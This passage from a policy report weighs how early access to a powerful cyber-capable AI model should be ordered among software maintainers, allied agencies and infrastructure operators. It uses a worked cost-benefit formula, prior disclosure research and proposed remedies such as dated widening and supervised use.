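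The share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell from 1.4% to about 0.5%, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. Suppose a firm used to disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploited 14 of them. If it now discloses 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to 0.56% even if no attacks were prevented. The result is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers. It is weaker evidence that access reduced attacks, though the number of exploited flaws might have risen without access.

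Early access also helped some companies that did not have it. Outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, now had to compete with Mythos to find them in the Glasswing firms' code. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

Anthropic did not choose the firms at random, and Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules. Mosk checked for signs that China had tightened disclosure around the launch and found none. A comparison with 26 large firms from other countries, through May 2026, also showed a large fall in the share of flaws that attackers were already exploiting when they were disclosed. The study supports giving maintainers early access, but it doesn't measure whether users installed the fixes or what a hospital or a national agency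 would gain from early access.

### The differential access framework

IAPS set out a general method for choosing recipients in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), before Glasswing existed. An AI company assesses how dangerous its model's cyber skills are, sets goals for the release and rates the defenders it might admit. It then uses all three to choose one of three approaches:

- **Promote access:** For lower-risk models, the company gives wide access and encourages defenders to use them.
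- **Manage access:** For medium-risk models, it checks users and gives more trusted ones more abilities.
- **Deny by default:** For the highest-risk models, it admits only a few defenders, or keeps the model and offers its results as a service.

The company rates defenders on two scales. Maturity is how secure an organisation is and how readily it can use AI tools, and criticality is how much other people depend on it.

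| Type of defender | Maturity | Criticality | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone defenders | High | High | Microsoft, Apple, large cloud and security companies, Britain's NCSC |
| Low-maturity critical actors | Low | High | Many power and water operators |
| Force multipliers | High | Lower | Independent researchers, universities |

The first two types have priority, but a power company with old equipment and no AI staff may get little from a model of its own. The framework therefore recommends reaching such operators through the companies that make and monitor their systems.

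Four sample schemes apply these ideas, and the programmes of 2026 resemble them closely:

- **Help for infrastructure suppliers (promote):** Many security companies and start-ups get early access to build tools for power grids and similar systems. OpenAI's vendor programme is similar.
- **Permission for researchers (manage):** Vetted researchers can ask for exploits that the model refuses to write for others. This is the basic design of Trusted Access for Cyber.
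- **A rapid response force (manage):** A small group of keystone defenders searches its own software for flaws. Glasswing began this way.
- **Attack testing as a service (deny by default):** The holder keeps the model and runs simulated attacks for defenders. Anthropic's code-scanning service is a milder version, because customers receive findings without prompting the model.

The framework is much less useful for choosing between countries. Its vetting criteria include an organisation's location and its ties to adversarial countries, so it treats foreign countries mainly as a risk. It lists the NCSC beside two American agencies but has no rule for which should get access first. Criticality depends partly on market share and number of users, which favours large countries. The framework warns that tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, but it doesn't account for the chance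 that an excluded ally will build a rival tool.

IAPS later turned to US government policy. Its early memo, *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, asked the government to test models, fund research, issue technical guidance, reward companies that support important defenders and promote adoption. In 2026, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt proposed a more specific plan in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. They argue that the companies' schemes focus too much on access and too little on whether defenders can use it. Cost is one obstacle, since Mythos is roughly 25 times as expensive to run as smaller models.

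Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt make three proposals:

- The government should negotiate agreements with AI companies that guarantee access to current and future models for priority agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators.
- Agencies should use AI to find and fix flaws in software that the government owns.
- Federal bodies should develop standards and tools for automated defence, including advice for operators who can't install a fix.

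The proposals concern American defenders, but an ally could copy all three. The argument about government software also strengthens allies' claim to early access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that only the US government can secure its own code. The same is true of a French tax authority that owns its software. Under a rule that orders access by ability to fix software, that authority counts as a maintainer and shouldn't have to wait with France's other operators.

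### A worked model

A simple formula makes the tradeoff between protection and leaks easier to see:

value of admitting a group early = *B* − *p* × *R* × *D*

- *B* is the damage that the group's early access prevents.
- *p* is the added chance that the capability leaks to attackers.
- *R* is the number of months of lead time left.
- *D* is the damage per month once attackers have the capability.

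All the numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary. *D* is 100.

| Group | *B* | *p* | Value with 6 months left | Value with 2 months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | 60 | 1% | 60 − 6 = +54 | 60 − 2 = +58 |
| An allied agency | 20 | 2% | 20 − 12 = +8 | 20 − 4 = +16 |
| A thousand small operators | 100 | 30% | 100 − 180 = −80 | 100 − 60 = +40 |

The operators would prevent the most damage, but with six months left they are the only group not worth admitting, because a leak then would give attackers the tool six months early. A leak with two months left would do much less harm. The benefit of admitting the operators equals the expected harm from a leak when *R* is *B* / (*p* × *D*), or 100/30, which is about 3.3 months.

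The allied agency's place in the order depends on its leak risk, which nobody can measure well. If that risk is 5% instead of 2%, the net value of admitting the agency with six months left is 20 − 30 = −10. The net value of admitting maintainers stays positive until their leak risk reaches 10%, ten times the assumed figure. A holder can therefore be fairly confident about admitting maintainers, but could reasonably disagree with an ally about admitting the ally's own agency.

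At −10, admitting the agency is still better if the expected harm from excluding it is more than 10. Suppose exclusion adds a 10% chance that the ally publishes an open-weight rival one month before attackers would otherwise have such a tool. The expected harm is 0.1 × 1 × 100, or 10, which is just enough to cancel the argument for exclusion. Mistral's open release shows that this risk is real, although Mistral began its security work before the Mythos restrictions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out within weeks.

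### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The case for admitting operators late assumes that *B* stays at 100 as the lead time shrinks. That is doubtful, because operators with less time can fix fewer flaws before attackers catch up. The table tests this assumption and two others.

| Assumptions for the thousand operators | Value |
|---|---|
| 6 months left, original figures | 100 − 180 = −80 |
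| 2 months left, *B* unchanged | 100 − 60 = +40 |
| 2 months left, *B* shrinks in proportion to *R* | 33 − 60 = −27 |
| 2 months left, only 60 of the original 100 shrinks with *R* | 60 − 60 = 0 |
| 6 months left, a leak comes halfway through on average | 100 − 90 = +10 |
| 6 months left, a leak adds only 30 a month to the damage | 100 − 54 = +46 |

If *B* shrinks in proportion to the lead time, the benefit and the expected harm from a leak fall together, so waiting never makes it worthwhile to admit the operators. But part of the benefit should last, since an installed fix still protects a hospital after attackers get the tool, and trained staff can keep using the tool to look for intruders. With two months left, admitting the operators is worthwhile if more than 40 of the original 100 units don't depend on the lead time, but nobody has measured that share.

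The original formula also assumes that a leak happens on the first day, as it did with Mythos Preview, but a thief could just as well steal an account in the fourth month. If leaks come halfway through on average, attackers gain only three months, and admitting the operators becomes slightly worthwhile even at the start.

*D* should count only the damage a leak would add beyond what attackers can already do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites an AISI test in which a second company's model scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. The paper accepts that restricting one model gives defenders some time, but argues it gives them less than the policy debate assumes. If attackers can misuse a rival model of similar skill, a leak of the restricted one adds less damage, so the holder can admit more defenders.

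The formula leaves out how groups affect each other. Once a capability has leaked, a second leak does little more harm, so adding up the harm from each group separately slightly overstates the danger. The benefits also depend on each other. Operators can't install fixes that maintainers haven't written, and operators who search shared software add to the maintainers' backlog.

### Two older models of disclosure

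Economists studied a related question before AI models could find flaws. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a body such as CERT/CC that decides how long a software maker has to fix a flaw before the details become public. The maker usually takes longer than is best for society, so a shorter deadline reduces total harm by pushing it to work faster. A longer deadline doesn't always produce a better fix.

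This supports setting an end date for any period of privileged access, but for a different reason. Time matters in the formula above because a leak does less harm later, whereas in Arora and colleagues' model a deadline makes the software company work harder. A deadline helps when the company is slow, but a volunteer with forty AI-written reports may be unable to work faster.

Arora and colleagues also considered users who can protect themselves without a fix, for example by switching off a feature. Such workarounds justify a shorter deadline, but they can increase total harm, because users who have them make things worse for those who don't. Early access could have a similar effect between countries, since criminals may turn to Portuguese banks if American ones become harder to attack.

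*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between software makers, users and a hacker. In this game, disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for zero-days with little effort. AI models are reducing that effort, so this result also favours a shorter period of secrecy. However, both papers deal with information about flaws, and a tool that finds new flaws stays dangerous for longer than that information does.

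### Four possible orders

Admitting **maintainers anywhere first** would put Microsoft, Germany's SAP and South Korea's Samsung on equal terms. Their fixes protect customers in every country, and the formula gives maintainers a positive value under all the assumptions tested above. Chinese maintainers such as Huawei and Lenovo are harder cases, because people in allied countries also use their products. Excluding them leaves flaws in those products for attackers to find, but Chinese rules require them to report such flaws to the state within two days. A holder can reduce the danger by sending them individual findings with a suggested fix instead of the tool.

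Under an **allies first** order, governments that have kept secrets in the past would get access first. Their agencies know which local operators matter most, but usually can't write the fix. The NSA did not tell Microsoft about the EternalBlue flaw for years, which shows how poorly an intelligence agency's priorities can fit the needs of defence. Alliance membership is also too broad to settle who needs what. Britain's AISI, for example, had Mythos Preview in April, while large British banks still had no date for access in July.

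A **home country first** order is the easiest to run, because one government can vet everyone under one set of laws. The first round would look much like that of a maintainers-first order, since many of the largest software makers are American. But in the next round, an American community bank would get access before SAP, a major German software maker.

This order also encourages a government to ignore damage abroad. Suppose only 5 of the 20 units of damage that the allied agency prevents would have been in the holder's country, while all the damage from a leak would be. At a leak risk of 2%, the expected damage from a leak is 12 units, so the holder's government calculates 5 − 12 = −7 and refuses, even though admitting the agency is worth 20 − 12 = +8 to the alliance.

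**Simultaneous release** treats countries equally, but attackers get the capability on the same day, so defenders lose their head start. It makes sense for something attackers already have, such as the Artex hacking tool, or a flaw that many people are likely to find at once. For a model like Mythos Preview in April 2026, simultaneous release would have deprived large maintainers of about seven months to fix their software.

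### A rule for the order

The evidence supports this order for a powerful new tool:

1. **Maintainers of widely used or critical software, in any country.** This includes governments that maintain their own code. A maintainer whose law forces it to hand over unexploited flaws gets findings about its own products instead of the tool.
2. **Organisations that protect many others,** such as national cyber agencies and security vendors. If their leak risk is in doubt, they start with findings or supervised use.
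3. **Operators that can act on what they find,** by a date the holder sets at the launch. Smaller ones get access through an agency or vendor.

Operators have to be admitted within a fairly narrow window. On the invented figures, admitting them becomes worthwhile about 100 days before attackers catch up. The median organisation in Verizon's study took 43 days to patch a flaw fully, so an operator admitted less than 43 days before attackers catch up is unlikely to finish in time. The holder also doesn't know how long its lead will last. If it lasts four months, the window opens about three weeks after launch, and if it lasts seven, almost four months after. A cautious holder would admit hospitals and power grids near the early end of that range, because a late fix does the most harm there.

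By this standard, Anthropic chose most of Glasswing's named launch partners well but opened access to others too late. It added power, water and healthcare organisations in June, after 56 days, which was reasonable, but it didn't open its Mythos models to general applications until October, about a month before an equivalent open-weight model became available.

### Remedies for those who wait

A holder can **share findings instead of the tool**. Suppose an allied agency sends its code to the holder and receives a list of flaws. It might get 15 units of benefit instead of 20, but its leak risk might fall from 5% to 0.5%. With six months left, the value rises from −10 to +12 (15 − 3). But the agency has to trust the holder with its code and with a list of its unfixed flaws. A German ministry may accept that for a public website but not for a defence system, especially if the holder works closely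 with the NSA.

**Supervised use** lets the agency's own staff work with the model under controls. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of giving outside testers access, including model theft, stolen logins and access that continues after the work has ended. Its safeguards include limiting each person's access to what the task requires and setting an end date. The paper covers evaluation access, but the same safeguards would suit an agency that needs a model for two weeks to check a country's hospital software. AISI's July accident shows that the sessions also need live monitoring and limits on internet connections.

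If the criteria were published, a hospital in Lyon would at least know what it has to do to qualify. The mailing list for Linux distributors is a good example, because its rules state who may join, how quickly members must release fixes and how long an embargo can last. The holder should publish results as well. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that if only a small closed group can use a model, the public can't tell whether the model reduced the total security work or shifted it to maintainers. Mosk's study answers part of that question from public records, but it can't count undisclosed flaws.

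**Dated widening** means announcing at launch when each further group can join. Each date should apply unless the holder gives a specific reason for delay, such as a leak or a failed security test. The holder can add milestones such as tested patches, but milestones without a date would let it postpone access indefinitely. If euro zone banks had known in April that they could join in July, they could have trained staff and set up secure accounts in the meantime.

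An **appeal** is most useful where the holder has a conflict of interest, for example when a European security company applies to an AI company whose partners compete with the applicant. The IAPS framework suggests that an outside body could run the vetting in such cases. That body would have to decide within days because the lead time is short, and it couldn't overrule an export order. An ally therefore needs a promise from the US government as well as from the company.

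Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies negotiate such guarantees but doubt that any promise can be fully credible. A government that controls access can also attach conditions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep lawfully obtained copies of open-weight models and the computers to run them, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. An ally's hospitals could still use such a model during a cut-off like the one in June.
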